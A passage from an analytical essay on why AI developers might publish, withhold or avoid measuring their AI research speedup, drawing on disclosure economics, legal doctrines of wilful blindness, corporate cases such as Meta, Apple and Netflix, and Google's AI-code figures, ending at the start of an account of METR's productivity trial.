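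A survey that gives a developer most of the internal value of a trial probably also tells it a good deal about its speedup, though. If the survey revealed the speedup accurately, the developer would know whether a trial was worth paying for, and every developer above 1.7x would run one to prove its figure. Outsiders would then value the silent developers at 1.35x. DeMarzo and colleagues find something similar when sellers have private information before they choose a test. Sellers with good news choose tests that are harder to pass to set themselves apart, so a seller who chooses an easy test appears to have bad news.

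A developer that relies on staff surveys has a reasonable defence, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The defence is weaker if the developer uses the same surveys to decide how many researchers to hire or how to divide its chips.

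## How organisations keep themselves from knowing

Knowledge in a company is spread across many people, but the models treat a developer as one mind that either has a figure for its research speedup or does not. An engineer may have timed her own team, a manager may have cancelled a study after seeing half the data, and the executive who talks to investors may have heard of neither. Whether the company has a figure then depends on what data its staff collected, who combined it and whom they told.

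*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) argues that ignorance can be an asset to an organisation, contrary to the common idea that knowledge gives power and ignorance takes it away. McGoey, a sociologist, examines the case of Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic that researchers linked to liver failure. In disputes over such drugs, she found, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show that they knew the least. They want plausible deniability, which means they can deny having known something and nobody can prove otherwise.

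### Ways of staying uninformed

The simplest way for an organisation to avoid learning something is not to commission a study of it. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch imagines a chief executive who suspects his staff of faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter to him again, and to keep away from engineers who might know about it. The refusal alone could pass for a budget decision, but the order never to mention the matter again is much harder to explain innocently.

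The best evidence that firms choose not to study the hazards of their products comes from the chemical industry. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blames the rules that American courts apply when people sue over illnesses that appear years after exposure. The victim must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause her illness. If the manufacturer has done no research, usually nobody has, and the case fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that tests its product may find a hazard and give the victim's lawyers the evidence they need. Some courts protect a manufacturer that did the best testing available at the time, but others don't, and the victim usually chooses where to sue.

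Wagner relies on a 1984 survey in which the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, looked for safety data on different classes of chemical.

| Class of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 25% |
| Pesticides | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce (48,523 of them) | 76% to 82% |

American law requires makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives to submit safety tests before sale, but it requires none for most of the chemicals in the last row. Wagner also looked at 43 little-studied chemicals and found that patents typically cited each one ten to a thousand times as often as researchers had tested it. Companies were investing in new uses for these chemicals, so the lack of testing wasn't simply due to a lack of interest.

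By the unraveling argument, makers of safe chemicals should test them to set themselves apart. According to Wagner, they don't because consumers assume most products are safe whether or not anybody has tested them. These consumers are naive outsiders in the sense used earlier, so a manufacturer loses almost nothing by staying silent.

Stopping a study early works much like never starting one, but is less embarrassing because the company can say that it did look. Suppose speedups are spread evenly from 1x to 3x. Half of all developers never start a study. The other half start one, and halfway through they learn only whether their speedup is above or below 2x. Those above 2x finish and publish, and those below stop. Outsiders who know all this estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.83x, the average across developers that never started (2x) and the smaller number that stopped (1.5x). A developer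 below 2x could instead finish and publish only if its result exceeded 1.83x, but that would raise outsiders' estimate by only about 0.014x on average. So it stops, and outsiders' estimate is about 0.33x higher than its own partial data justify. It can also truthfully say that it has no completed measurement.

A company can also be ignorant of something its staff know in pieces. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis illustrates this with money. If somebody hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to tell whether you have five dollars, but you don't know until you add the amounts and get $4.94. At an AI developer, one team may log the hours researchers spend coding, another may record how long experiments wait for chips, and project managers may know how long projects take. Anyone with all three records could estimate a research speedup in a few days.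 If nobody has the job of combining them, the company can honestly report that it has no figure. Kornhauser (2020) argues in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* that questions about a group's deliberate ignorance become questions about how the group distributes knowledge and the authority to decide.

An executive who must make public statements has a particular reason not to learn what others in the company know. Nelson argues that prosecutors of corporate crime rely heavily on what people say, which pushes wrongdoing down into middle management and leads to "disclosure-driven willful blindness". A chief executive who has never seen an estimate of AI research speedup can, without lying, tell investors that the company has none.

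Organisations may also never write down what they have found. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers avoid learning whether a client is guilty. They rarely ask "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police have, and they cut off a client who seems eager to confess. A manager can do the same by asking a research team whether there is "anything we need to act on" without asking for the measured speedup.

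In terms of Dye's model, an unwritten finding barely counts as a figure, since the developer can't later prove it. It is also harder to leak. As in the earlier example, the possibility of leaks makes silence safer, but only while outsiders think a figure could leak. If they know that a developer keeps its findings out of writing, the absence of leaks reassures them less, so silence protects the developer less.

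Companies can route written findings through lawyers. In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending existing data to a lawyer doesn't hide the data. But a report that lawyers commissioned in order to advise the company may stay out of court. The company can still waive the privilege if the result is good, though it may then have to hand over related documents. Privilege therefore preserves the choice between disclosure and silence that an informed developer has in Dye's model, while adding a small burden to disclosure.

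The last method is to measure something, but too weakly for anyone to act on it. *Uncomfortable knowledge*, by the anthropologist Steve Rayner, describes four ways institutions keep out information that contradicts the simplified picture of the world they need in order to function. Denial is refusing to acknowledge the information, and dismissal is acknowledging it but rejecting it as faulty. Diversion is setting up an activity to draw attention elsewhere. Displacement is managing an easier substitute for the real problem. A developer would be doing this if it tracked the share of code that AI writes and treated that as its answer on research speedups. Displacement is the hardest to criticise because the substitute is a real measurement and may be a good one.

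### Experiments on people who would rather not know

Economists have shown in the laboratory that people avoid information that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave one player a choice between two ways to split money with a stranger. Option A paid the player $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid each $5. Of the players who saw these payoffs, 74% chose B.

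In a second version, A still paid the player $6 and B still paid $5, but the player didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A was better for both. The player could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the payoffs were the original ones, fewer than half of the players chose the even split. Dana and colleagues called this leeway to act selfishly "moral wiggle room". A third version is closer to how companies work. Two players decided together, and the stranger got the bad outcome only if both chose A. Most players chose A.

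In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. They found evidence that some people avoid the information because not knowing gives them an excuse and protects their self-image.

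How many players stay ignorant depends on what happens if they do nothing. The economist Zachary Grossman varied this in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014). He found that 45% stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. This suggests that many people will accept ignorance that comes from inaction, but very few will actively choose it. At a company, doing nothing usually means not measuring. Grossman's result suggests that if a developer's systems produced a speedup estimate automatically, few managers would order its removal, even if the same managers would never have asked for it.

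These players played individually for small sums and could learn the truth for free. Researchers at a developer have careers at stake, and a proper study takes months. Both differences probably make researchers more likely to avoid finding out, but the experiments don't measure that.

### What the law requires anyone to prove

If ignorance always worked as a defence, people would arrange to be ignorant before committing fraud. American courts therefore treat someone who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as having known it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans point out in *Dynamics of Willful Blindness* that the phrase contradicts itself if taken literally, because a person must have some idea of a fact to avoid it deliberately, and so isn't truly blind to it.

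The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) dealt with this problem in a case about deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer with an order from one of SEB's American competitors, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Because the fryer was made for a foreign market, it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patent, but didn't tell him it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

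SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and the Court held that this requires knowledge of the infringement. Wilful blindness is enough if the defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court made this test stricter than recklessness, which requires only that the defendant knew of a substantial and unjustified risk, and it rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability". By commissioning a study and then sabotaging it, Pentalpha left better evidence against itself than if it had commissioned no study.

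It is less clear that declining to investigate counts as a deliberate action. One appeals court decision that the Supreme Court cites with approval found deliberate ignorance where a defendant had strong warning signs and intentionally failed to investigate them. Without such signs, a company that never gets round to a study is probably safe.

Applied to a developer, the first requirement matters most. Suppose a law imposed duties on developers that know their research speedup is above 2.5x. A developer that thinks every figure from 1x to 3x is equally likely puts the chance of being above 2.5x at 25%, which is hardly a high probability. If a staff survey shows that the speedup is somewhere between 2.3x and 3x, the chance rises to 71%. Refusing to run a proper study now looks much more like wilful blindness. Loose measurement therefore protects a developer only while its results are reassuring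 or vague. (The doctrine also matters only where a legal duty depends on knowledge. A developer's voluntary safety policy may not create one.)

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in Global-Tech, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that whether the two are equally blameworthy is a hard moral question for legislators. A lawyer who avoids learning that his client will lie may not be as culpable as one who knowingly presents false testimony. Kennedy cited Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), which proposes that contrived ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. On this view, a developer could defend not measuring its AI speedup by showing that the study would take too many researchers off more important work, but not by showing that the result would be inconvenient.

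Wilful blindness concerns what a particular person believed, so it is hard to apply to a company whose knowledge is divided among its employees. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) involved a customer, James McDonough, who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch. Banks had to report any cash transaction above that amount. McDonough presented two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the teller handed him the whole sum. He did this 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984, and the bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted two former head tellers of aiding the failure to report, and McDonough of all charges.

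The appeals court upheld the conviction. It accepted that a bank knows what its employees collectively know, so if one employee knows part of the reporting rule and a colleague knows another part, the bank knows both. The offence also had to be wilful, but a prosecutor doesn't have to find a single guilty employee to prove that. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a student summary of the case, a prosecutor can show wilfulness through "flagrant organizational indifference" to the company's legal duties.

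Other courts have been less willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a company's guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who had no contact with each other. Diamantis complains that current doctrines either treat no information inside a company as knowledge or risk treating all of it as knowledge. Totalling the cheques at the Bank of New England took only simple addition, which the teller did each time she counted out the cash. Estimating a research speedup takes weeks of analysis and depends on contested assumptions, so even a court that followed the Bank of New England decision might hesitate to find that a developer knew its speedup just because the logs existed.

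### Meta's research on harm to its users

The best-known recent dispute over a company's own research concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. American school districts are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. In unredacted filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025, they describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to Meta documents they cite, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

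The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and published nothing, and that staff dismissed the result as a product of negative media coverage of the company. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

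Meta denies this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the full record would show a decade of research and of changes to protect teenagers. The plaintiffs chose the quotations to support their lawsuit.

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on the safety of children who use its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening studies on sensitive subjects, and sometimes blocking them, after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021. They also alleged that researchers were encouraged to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would cover their work, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his manager ordered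 him to delete a recording of an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had approached his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta called this a false narrative assembled from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

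The two sets of allegations describe different things. If the plaintiffs are right about Project Mercury, several employees knew the result, and Meta had a figure in Dye's sense and concealed it. On their account, the ignorance came afterwards, when nobody ran follow-up studies. Meta in effect replies that a flawed study doesn't produce a figure, so it never had one. Both sides agree that data existed but disagree about whether it amounted to knowledge. The same argument could easily arise over a research speedup, because every method of measuring one has known flaws.

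The virtual reality allegations are closer to the production of ignorance, because lawyers allegedly blocked studies and researchers allegedly learned not to ask certain questions. American law gives companies a motive to avoid this knowledge. The main children's privacy statute applies to a general-audience service only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a company that learns how many young children use its headsets may acquire new duties.

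Using lawyers in this way has limits. In October 2025, in a suit by the District of Columbia's attorney general, a judge there ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers about their findings. Privilege doesn't cover legal advice sought to further a crime or fraud, and she concluded that this exception applied. Meta disagreed, saying that the discussions were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted any findings.

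### Cost, habit and evidence of intent

Most corporate ignorance is probably not deliberate. This is partly true even of the chemical industry. Wagner cites Eads and Reuter's study of nine companies, which found that responsibility for design was so divided, and the pressure to get products to market so strong, that officials could wrongly assume someone else in the company had done the safety tests. The extent of safety research depended mainly on senior managers' commitment to it. Cost also matters. A cancer study of one chemical cost $2–4 million in the mid-1990s, and rivals who sold the same chemical would benefit from the results without paying.

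The National Research Council also found that the amount of testing was unrelated to how worrying a chemical looked or how much of it companies made. If firms had been avoiding bad news in particular, we would expect them to have tested worrying chemicals less than others, so the finding looks more like general indifference. It is not conclusive, because if firms also cared about safety, they would have tested worrying chemicals more, and avoidance might have cancelled that out.

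Wagner's data also can't show whether manufacturers didn't know about harms or concealed them. She acknowledges that manufacturers may have tested their products privately and reported nothing. For the 43 chemicals, 95% of the published studies of human health came from universities and research institutions, which is what we would expect whether manufacturers never tested or never published. Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies will spend money to discredit public research suggesting that their activities are harmful. A company that does this is at least paying attention to the question, which weakens its claim that nobody had thought to look.

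Divided attention and deliberate avoidance can also combine to keep an organisation ignorant. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) examines organisations where labour is divided, people have different ranks and motives are mixed. A team may lose track of a question by accident, and a manager who notices may decide to leave things that way, without either act looking like a cover-up.

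The useful evidence is therefore about choices between alternatives. One kind is a record showing that someone proposed a study and why it was refused. Another is a comparison of a study's cost with its value to the developer. In the previous section's model, a developer runs any study whose internal value exceeds its cost, unless it fears what the result would reveal or trigger. A developer that spends billions on chips but declines a cheap study that would help it divide them between research teams would need to explain why. It would also matter if staff removed a decisive fact from a study, as Pentalpha did, or if managers used an estimate to set budgets while telling outsiders that they had none.

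A single cancelled study is weak evidence that a company avoids bad news, even if the early results were bad. Suppose an ordinary company cancels 20% of its studies, whatever the early results, while a company that avoids bad news cancels 20% of those with good early results and 80% of those with bad ones. If outsiders initially see a 20% chance that a company avoids bad news, one cancelled study with bad early results raises that to 50%, and two raise it to 80%. Two cancelled studies with good early results would leave it at 20%. To judge whether Meta stopped Project Mercury because of its method, outsiders would want to know whether Meta also stopped studies with the same flaws when the results were flattering.

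Outsiders seldom have such records. In the Bank of New England case, a grand jury obtained them, and in the Meta case, plaintiffs got them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. No comparable lawsuit has yet forced an AI developer to produce its internal discussions about measuring research speedups.

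## Starting, continuing and stopping a published series

A developer that has published its research speedup once can't easily claim later that it has no figure. Its staff have already collected the data, chosen a method and persuaded management to release the result, and they could do it again the next year with less effort. If the developer then publishes nothing, outsiders will suspect that it has a new figure that it doesn't like.

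In Dye's model, one publication pushes *p* for the next period towards 1, by an amount that depends on the method. Staff can easily repeat a quarterly survey, so after one publication outsiders can be almost sure that the next result exists. A trial in which a hundred researchers gave up AI for three months is much weaker evidence that there will be a figure next year. Once a developer has published figures for the same measure several times, it has a disclosure series, meaning that outsiders expect the next figure and notice if it doesn't come.

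### How a precedent affects the first decision

Einhorn and Ziv (2008) modelled a firm that foresees this. Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, compares their model with his own. With a developer in place of the firm, Einhorn and Ziv's model works as follows.

1. Each year the developer may or may not learn its figure. If it learned this year's, it is more likely to learn next year's.
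2. A developer with a figure publishes it or stays silent. Publishing has a cost, and everyone knows how large it is.
3. If the developer publishes, outsiders raise their *p* for next year. If it stays silent, they lower it.
4. A developer that published this year therefore finds that silence is worth less next year. It publishes a wider range of figures and pays the cost more often.
5. The developer foresees this, so it needs a better figure before it will publish for the first time.

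Einhorn and Ziv call this an implicit commitment, and expect it to be strongest for firms with a long history of silence. That makes sense, because outsiders have come to think such a firm probably has no figures, so its first publication changes their minds the most.

In the two-year example in which ignorance tends to last, *p* is 0.75 and publishing has no drawback in itself. Suppose now that a developer with a figure this year has a 96% chance of having one next year, and a developer without one has a 10% chance. If the developer publishes this year, outsiders put next year's *p* at 0.96 and will assume a speedup of 1.33x if it is silent then. If it stays silent this year, they put next year's *p* at about 0.57 and will assume 1.79x if it is silent again. The developer now hides any figure below 1.82x, compared with 1.72x in the earlier version. At 1.75x, hiding lowers outsiders' estimate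 by 0.08x this year but raises it by about 0.14x on average next year.

Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, studies senders who deliberately hide good news along with bad, or hide some good news and publish some bad, so that their later silences won't suggest bad news.

Firms that publish a forecast one year tend to publish one the next. The first forecast may lead to the second, or the firm may have the same reasons to publish every year. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* uses a quasi-natural experiment to separate these explanations, and attributes 70.3% of the correlation over time to the past decision itself.

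### What a precedent costs

Outsiders will value the developer less if it later goes quiet, but this doesn't lower their average valuation, so it doesn't explain the developer's reluctance. With *p* at 0.96, a developer publishes in 80% of years, with an average figure of 2.17x, and outsiders value it at 1.33x in the other 20%. The overall average is 2x. With *p* at 0.57, it publishes in 35% of years, with an average figure of 2.40x, and outsiders value it at 1.79x in the rest. The overall average is again 2x. Outsiders who reason correctly and don't mind risk are right on average whatever *p* is, so the less they value a silent developer, the less often it is silent.

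The reluctance in the example comes entirely from what a silent developer can gain. It has a 96% chance of having a figure next year, but outsiders put the chance at 57%. Their mistake gives it the 0.14x gain, at the expense of developers that really have no figure. But this explanation works only where outsiders seriously doubt that the firm is informed. Executives of large listed companies are wary of setting precedents even though hardly anybody doubts that these companies have internal earnings forecasts.

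Graham et al. (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, about 306 of whom answered questions on why they limit voluntary disclosure.

| Reason for limiting disclosure | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a precedent that may be difficult to continue | 69.6% | 14.7% |
| Protecting company secrets or competitive position | 58.8% | 24.8% |
| Avoiding lawsuits if results differ from forecasts | 46.4% | 25.5% |
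| Avoiding unwanted scrutiny by regulators | 20.3% | 56.7% |

Several executives told the researchers that they wouldn't start publishing earnings forecasts, or non-financial indicators of future performance, because they might later want to stop. One compared it to "getting on a treadmill". A research speedup is a non-financial indicator of this kind. The low number for regulators may be misleading because executives might not want to admit to avoiding them, as Graham et al. point out.

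One possible reason for the wariness is proprietary cost. Suppose this cost is 0.2x per publication, and next year's *p* is again 0.96 after publishing and 0.57 after silence. A developer with a precedent then publishes 68% of the time next year, at an expected cost of 0.14x, and one without publishes 48% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.10x. The difference is small, but it recurs every year that the precedent lasts.

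A developer may also stay silent because it expects bad news to continue. Suppose it privately expects next year's speedup to be between 1x and 2x, while outsiders still expect anything from 1x to 3x. Its valuation next year will average 1.55x if it publishes a good figure this year and 1.81x if it stays silent. Publishing now lowers next year's average by 0.26x, nearly twice the reduction for a developer with ordinary prospects.

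Managers may also dislike risk more than investors do. After a publication, the developer's valuation next year has a standard deviation of about 0.54x, compared with 0.40x after silence. An executive who owns a lot of shares, or whose job depends on avoiding surprises, may care about this wider spread even though the average is no worse. Graham et al. describe a firm that paid for smoother results by buying financial contracts to spread an unexpected $400 million gain over the next ten quarters.

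### When a record of publishing makes silence safer

A published figure can also show outsiders what sort of developer they are dealing with. Bird describes a model by Beyer and Dye (2012) in which some managers publish everything they learn and others publish only what suits them. In the model, a reputation for publishing everything is valuable, so even a self-interested manager sometimes releases bad news to earn one.

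In the running example with *p* at 0.75, if outsiders think there is an even chance that the developer publishes whatever it finds, they value its silence at 1.77x, up from 1.67x. If they were certain, they would value it at 2x, as they would under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose. Publishing a poor figure shows that the developer can measure, which lowers the value of its later silence, but also suggests that it doesn't hide bad results, which raises that value. Publishing a good figure has only the first effect.

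In Bird's own model, outsiders don't know how much disclosure costs each firm. A firm that publishes convinces them that its cost is low, so they judge its later silences more harshly, but they also value it more because future disclosures will cost it less. Firms with low costs publish more often than they would if there were only one period, and firms with high costs publish less often. Every firm can end up publishing everything, but only if costs are low on average and vary widely, and firms discount the future more than the market does. A developer that routinely released figures on how it divides its chips would signal to outsiders that rivals can't make much use of those figures.

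Silence can even be good news if firms risk punishment for hiding bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies a firm whose value moves between high and low, and which may be sued if outsiders discover that it concealed a fall. It mentions GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for offences that included withholding data on the heart risks of a diabetes drug. When investors expect firms to report bad news, they take silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong, and firms with moderately good news save the cost of announcing it. Silence is only partly reassuring, though, because in equilibrium firms reveal bad news only some of the time. If developers had to correct speedup figures that were no longer true, outsiders would have some reason to think that a published figure of 2x still held when the developer said nothing more. Without such a duty, they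 have little reason to think so.

### Firms that stopped giving guidance

Quarterly earnings guidance, a company's forecast of its own next results, is the best-studied series that companies have been free to stop publishing. In the early 2000s investors, business groups and academics urged American companies to give it up, arguing that it made managers focus too much on the next quarter. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) and *Is silence golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) examine companies that stopped. The details below come from a 2008 draft of the first paper and a 2006 draft of the second.

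| | Houston and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that stopped | 222, most of them without saying so | 96, all of which announced it |
| Period | 2002 to early 2005 | October 2000 to January 2006 |
| Before stopping | Falling earnings and missed forecasts | Poor share returns over the past year |
| Other information from the firm afterwards | Less | More, in earnings press releases |
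| Number of analysts following the firm | Fell at firms that stopped quietly | No change |
| Analysts' forecasts | Less accurate and further apart | Less accurate and further apart |

Both studies found that troubled firms were the most likely to stop. Houston and colleagues, who compared 222 firms that stopped with 676 that continued, also found that firms were more likely to stop after a change of top management or when their earnings were hard to predict. Stopping didn't appreciably increase long-term investment, which was its intended purpose.

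Share prices at the firms in the other study fell by an average of 4.8% in the three days around the announcement. The fall was larger at firms that went on to perform worse, so investors were partly right to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2011 version that firms announced a stop either because they didn't expect good news to report or because they had long-term investors and so less need to give guidance. Some of the firms may therefore have had an innocent motive, even though prices fell on average.

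The two papers disagree about whether firms made up for the missing forecasts, probably because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted words in press releases. Houston and colleagues sorted the contents of releases, quarterly filings and conference calls into eight categories, and found less information about the future. Padding is less likely to distort Houston and colleagues' method. In both studies analysts forecast less accurately afterwards, which would be unlikely if firms had fully replaced the missing information.

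A company can stop publishing a figure more easily when others stop too. Coca-Cola announced in December 2002 that it would end its earnings guidance, and a wave of other firms followed, at least 13 of which cited what other companies were doing. According to Houston and colleagues, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged a large group of successful companies to stop so that investors would no longer associate stopping with failure. If several leading AI developers stopped publishing a figure in the same month, outsiders could likewise infer less from each one's silence.

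A company that stops publishing a series without saying so gives investors no announcement to react to, and they may be slow to notice that the series has stopped. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* argues that investors at first overprice firms that give no guidance, and that these firms' earnings then turn out worse.

### Apple and Netflix

Apple had published quarterly iPhone unit sales since the phone's launch in 2007. On 1 November 2018 its finance chief, Luca Maestri, told investors that it would stop reporting unit sales for iPhones, iPads and Macs, starting with the next quarter's results. He argued that the units sold in any 90 days didn't necessarily represent the strength of the business, and Apple promised to start publishing separate profit margins for products and services. In the quarter it had just reported, iPhone unit sales were almost flat while iPhone revenue rose 29%, because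 customers were buying more expensive phones. Apple's shares fell 6.6% the next day.

Investors were also reacting to a disappointing revenue forecast that Apple gave the same evening, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of stopping alone. Still, the suspicious investors were soon proved right. On 2 January 2019 Apple cut the forecast from at least $89 billion to about $84 billion, mainly because of weak iPhone sales in China, and its shares fell 10% the next day. Apple's managers may not have known in November how bad the quarter would be, since they had just published a forecast that was too high.

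Netflix was in a much stronger position when it announced it would stop. On 18 April 2024 it reported 9.3 million new subscribers, far more than analysts expected, and said it would no longer publish quarterly subscriber numbers from the first quarter of 2025. It explained that these numbers mattered less now that it also earned money from advertising and charged several prices. Its shares fell 9% the next day, though here too the company had forecast slightly less revenue than analysts had hoped for.

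Netflix kept publishing its subscriber numbers for the rest of 2024. The last figure, in January 2025, was a record 18.9 million new subscribers, and the shares rose about 10%. In April 2025 Netflix published its first results without the number, and the shares rose slightly. The long notice probably helped, because in April 2024 Netflix couldn't have known its subscriber numbers for 2025. Outsiders could infer at most that it expected slower growth, and they had three more reports in which to check. Netflix also reserved the right to announce milestones, which come out only when the news is good, and in January 2026 it said that it had passed 325 million subscribers.

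Both companies still had to publish audited revenue and profit every quarter, which limited how much they could hide. If an AI developer stopped publishing its research speedup, outsiders would have no audited figure that could substitute for it nearly as well.

### Google's share of code written by AI

Among AI developers, Google has come close to publishing a series of this sort, although its figure is the share of code that AI writes, not a research speedup. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Google later gave figures of 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

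The figures come at irregular intervals, so any one silence is hard to interpret. Suppose outsiders are certain that Google calculates the share every quarter, but its executives mention it in only half of all quarters, for reasons unrelated to the number. Outsiders should then treat a silent quarter as they would if *p* were 0.5. In the speedup example, they would estimate a speedup of 1.83x from silence, compared with 1x for a silent firm that everybody expected to report each quarter. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it plans to publish its index of AI research automation regularly, which would make a missing figure conspicuous.

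Every figure so far has been higher than the one before. The share may well have gone up without a break, given how fast coding models have improved. But we would see the same record if executives quoted the share only when it reached a new high.

The share of code written by AI can't go above 100%, and a series that tracks it becomes less useful as it nears that ceiling. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of the time on a research project, code written by AI takes no time, and the rest of the project is unaffected. AI shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% then correspond to speedups of 1.08x, 1.18x, 1.29x and 1.43x. If AI later began to design experiments as well and the speedup rose to 3x, the share would stay at 100%. The speedup could also fall because experiments waited longer for chips, with no change in the share.

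As a published percentage nears 100%, a developer also has less reason to keep reporting it. An increase from 96% to 97% is unimpressive, especially if rivals report similar figures. Stopping at that point has an innocent explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer lost interest in the number or the number began to fall. The natural next step is to switch to a measure with more room to grow, such as the share of projects that AI runs from start to finish. A developer that has already calculated several such measures can publish the one that looks best.

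### Changing the definition

A developer can also keep the series and change what it counts. The share of code written by AI has no standard definition. In June 2024 Google researchers wrote on the company's research blog that AI was completing 50% of code characters. They counted the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. Four months later Pichai's figure for all new code was a little over a quarter. Both figures could be accurate, since they measure different things. In October 2024 Pichai spoke of code that AI generated, but in April 2025 he spoke of code that involved people accepting AI suggestions, which could include a file where AI wrote a single line.

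Suppose AI writes 40 of every 100 new lines of code at a developer, while engineers type 30 and paste in 30. The AI share is 40%. A year later AI writes 36, and engineers type 24 and paste in 40, so the share by the same definition has dropped to 36%. If the developer now leaves out pasted code, it can truthfully report 60%, and a reader who doesn't check the footnote will see an increase of 20 points.

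For a developer with a disappointing figure, changing the definition can be more attractive than stopping. Suppose a developer has published speedups for some time, so that *p* is 0.96 and outsiders would value it at 1.33x if it went silent. It has measured 1.2x, but a looser definition would give 2x. If outsiders don't notice the change, they value it at 2x. If they do, they conclude that it had a figure it didn't want to publish, and value it at 1.17x, the average of the figures that developers hide. The developer does better by changing the definition unless the chance that outsiders notice is above 80%. This calculation leaves out the harm from readers also doubting its earlier figures, which could be considerable for a developer with a long series.

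A developer can have good reasons to change a metric's definition. Counting typed characters, for example, made sense when AI completed single lines for engineers, but makes little sense when an agent writes the whole program. The developer can still publish the old and new figures side by side for one or two reporting periods, which takes almost no extra work because it already has the data for both. If it publishes only the new figure, outsiders should suspect that the old one would have looked worse.

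## How a research speedup can be measured, and why a developer might not know it

Measuring a research speedup directly would require comparing the developer with an identical one doing the same research without AI. Since that isn't possible, every method measures something easier, such as how long a task takes or how much code engineers produce, and the result must then be converted into a speedup. The conversion is usually the weakest step, so an honest developer has good reason to say it doesn't know its speedup. A developer that would rather not disclose its speedup can give the same reason.

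### Trials that withhold AI

The most careful way to measure how AI affects a worker's speed is to randomly choose which tasks the worker may use it on, then compare how long the tasks take. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of this kind at METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

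Sixteen experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then allowed AI for 136 tasks and ruled it out for 110. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't look better by producing longer code or more pieces of work.

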